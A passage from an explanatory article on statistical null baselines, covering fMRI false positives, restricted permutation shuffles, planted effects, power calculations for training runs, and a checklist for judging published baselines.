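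Suppose such an artifact adds 1 to the result of all 20 people in a group. Their average is 1, but randomly flipping the signs of their results typically gives an average only about 1/√20, or 0.22, from zero, so the artifact looks highly significant. In a comparison between two groups, the artifact cancels because both groups contain it. Eklund and colleagues brought the single-group tests to the right false-positive rate in all their datasets only when they both removed artifacts from the scans and used two-sided tests.

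Some critics argued that the scans were not a true null because every volunteer had the same invented schedule. Volunteers might by chance have done something that coincided with it, such as settling down at the start. The follow-up study gave each person a different random schedule, and the false-positive rates did not fall.

The original paper also overstated how much research was affected. It implied that the problem cast doubt on about 40,000 studies, which was roughly the number of all published fMRI papers. Nichols soon wrote that he regretted the figure and made a rough estimate from surveys of the literature. About 80% of the papers contained original data. Of those, 59% corrected for multiple tests; of those, 79% tested clusters; and of those, 24% used the lenient threshold. Applying these shares to the 40,000 gives about 3,600 papers. Another 13,000 had made no correction at all,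 which is the problem that the dead salmon illustrates.

The journal at first refused to correct the claim but later agreed. The new wording refers only to "a number of fMRI studies" and to weakly significant results. *FMRI Clustering and False Positive Rates* (2017), a reply about AFNI, one of the software packages, still called the conclusions "unnecessarily alarmist" because they focused on the highest false positive rates.

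As Discover's *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream* points out, a 70% chance of at least one false positive doesn't mean that 70% of findings are false. If a study finds nine real clusters and has a 70% chance of adding one false cluster, only about 7% of the clusters in such studies are false.

### Exchangeability and restricted shuffles

A permutation test is valid if the observations are exchangeable when there is no effect, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but grouped observations usually aren't, which is why the earlier example with ten photographs of each object needed an object-by-object shuffle.

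To see how much this matters, suppose a dataset has 20 objects with ten photographs each. A researcher randomly gives ten objects one label and ten the other, then compares a network's average score on the two sets. If scores for photographs of the same object have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of each average is larger than for independent photographs by a factor of

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7.

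Shuffling individual photographs makes the standard deviation of the shuffled differences too small by a factor of √3.7, or about 1.9, so a test meant to give 5% false positives gives about 31%. Shuffling whole objects avoids this error and still leaves 184,756 possible arrangements.

The right shuffle depends on how the researchers assigned the labels. If every item in a group has the same label, they should shuffle the labels between whole groups. If labels vary within each group, they should shuffle them only inside the groups.

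*Does the way we write a theory change the program* (Panossian, 2026) gives an example of the second case. The study used 320 language model calls to test whether the format of a written theory affects the programs that the models build from it. The calls came in 16 blocks, and one coin flip per block decided which half received which format. The test therefore swaps the two formats across a whole block or not at all, which gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 arrangements. Shuffling all 320 calls freely would treat the 16 independent coin flips as if there were hundreds.

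Restricted shuffles can leave too few arrangements. With four blocks there would be only 16, so the smallest possible p-value would be 1/16, and no result could pass at 0.05. Shuffling data collected over time can also leave too few arrangements. *Increasing the reliability of data analysis of functional magnetic resonance imaging* shuffled brain scans in blocks of time and excluded 16 datasets because 72 time points would have given too few blocks.

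Researchers can also test whether pooled evaluations are exchangeable. Xu and colleagues pooled 11 evaluations run at different times on a commercial server, so some could have been systematically better than others. To check, they compared the variation in the number of correct answers between evaluations with the variation expected from independent attempts. The ratio was 0.966, where 1 would be a perfect match, so pooling them was reasonable.

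### Planting an effect

A baseline reading of zero means little if the test would also miss a real effect. Researchers can check for this by planting an effect of known size and seeing whether the test detects it. For programming tasks that asked for a new function, *Φ-Bench* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) required the unfinished starting code to fail at least one test and a reference solution to pass them all. A broken test that rejected every program would have met the first condition but not the second.

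Shen and Li needed both kinds of check in their audit of unlearned networks. The 2.55-point fall in their control had exposed the faulty image preparation. They also planted known shifts to find out which effects their statistics could detect. They had decided to count an average shift of up to 1.2 percentage points as no shift. For two of the three main families of networks, the test had enough power to support a conclusion of no shift.

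The third family contained only three variants of its unlearning procedure, and networks from the same variant tended to shift together. The confidence interval for the family's average extended 2.59 points in each direction. With a planted shift of zero, the interval ran from about −2.6 to +2.6, and with a planted shift of 3 points, from +0.4 to +5.6. Both intervals included values above and below 1.2, so the test couldn't classify either shift. Shen and Li withdrew their verdict on this family, even though its average shift, 2.47 points, was the largest.

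They could still draw conclusions about individual networks. For each one, they repeated the measurement ten times with different random samples of the retained data and counted the network as shifted only if all ten results exceeded the margin. If its median shift were exactly at the margin, this would happen with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.001. After correcting for the number of networks, they found that 47 of 221 had shifted.

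A planted effect tests only the steps that come after it. Shen and Li added their planted shifts to accuracy changes they had already calculated, which tested the statistics but not the image preparation. Even perfect recovery of the shifts would not have revealed the fault that the control exposed.

The planted effect also has to be about as small as the effect researchers hope to find, and the intervention has to actually produce it. *Benchmarking Protein Structure Tokenizers as Generation Targets for Language Models* lists an intervention that moved an error measure only from 0.506 to 0.507 and calls it "too gentle to test anything".

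### How many runs to use

Researchers can estimate power before they run an experiment. Suppose they want to detect a difference d between the average results of two training methods, and results vary from run to run with standard deviation s. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of runs per method is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s²/d².

The 1.96 sets the false-positive rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. If the difference is 0.2 percentage points and the standard deviation is 0.3, then n = 2 × 7.84 × 0.09/0.04, or about 36 runs per method. Detecting a 0.1-point difference takes four times as many. With three runs per method, the test would detect the 0.2-point difference only about one time in ten, and it would reach 80% power only if the difference were about 0.9 points.

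Matched seeds can reduce the number of runs needed. If the results of matched runs have a correlation of 0.5, about 18 pairs are enough. Extra baseline runs also help when they take less compute than training runs, as they do for a frozen model. In the example, 24 runs of the new method and 72 of the baseline give the same power as 36 of each.

Pooling baseline evaluations made the test in *Phantom Gains* much more sensitive. With one baseline evaluation, a trained model would have needed seven correct answers out of 128 for the test to detect a gain on a problem the original model had never solved. With 11 evaluations, it needed two. If training had raised the success rate on such a problem to 5%, the test would have had a 46% chance of detecting the gain with one evaluation and a 99% chance with 11.

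Showing that an effect is absent also takes many runs. Even if the true difference is exactly zero, it takes about 39 runs per method to have an 80% chance that the whole confidence interval falls within 0.2 points of zero.

More test questions can't replace more training runs. For one training seed, Xu and colleagues estimated that a self-training method lost between 0.46 and 0.79 problems for each one it gained, an interval that covered only the uncertainty from the choice of problems. Across three seeds, the ratio of losses to gains ranged from 0.55 to 1.53.

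Repeated answers to the same prompt add less information than answers to new prompts. In the 50-prompt safety test from the same study, each model answered every prompt four times, but the 200 answers gave only as much information as about 70 to 110 independent ones. Three runs of this test on the same trained model gave changes in the refusal rate of −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points. Only the second was statistically significant, and a team that ran the test once could have got that result and reported it as a safety problem.

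### A checklist for readers

These questions can help a reader judge a published null baseline:

- **Why should the effect be absent?** Randomness alone isn't a guarantee, since clipping can give training on random rewards a consistent direction.
- **Would a correct method give a different result here?** A trained and a random network may both respond to the only object in an image, so similar saliency maps need not mean that the method failed.
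- **Did the baseline go through every step of the real analysis?** This includes the data preparation, the number of checkpoints and any selection of the best layer or score.
- **Could the suspected artifact occur in the baseline?** If its cause is missing, a clean result doesn't rule it out.
- **What was the baseline's value, and how many runs is it based on?** A single zero is weak evidence. If the value wasn't zero, the researchers should have looked for the cause before subtracting it.
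- **Which observations were independent?** Shuffles and error bars should follow the groups in the data.
- **What is the smallest effect that the test could have found?** A planted effect or a power calculation should answer this, and a planted effect should enter before the steps most likely to fail.
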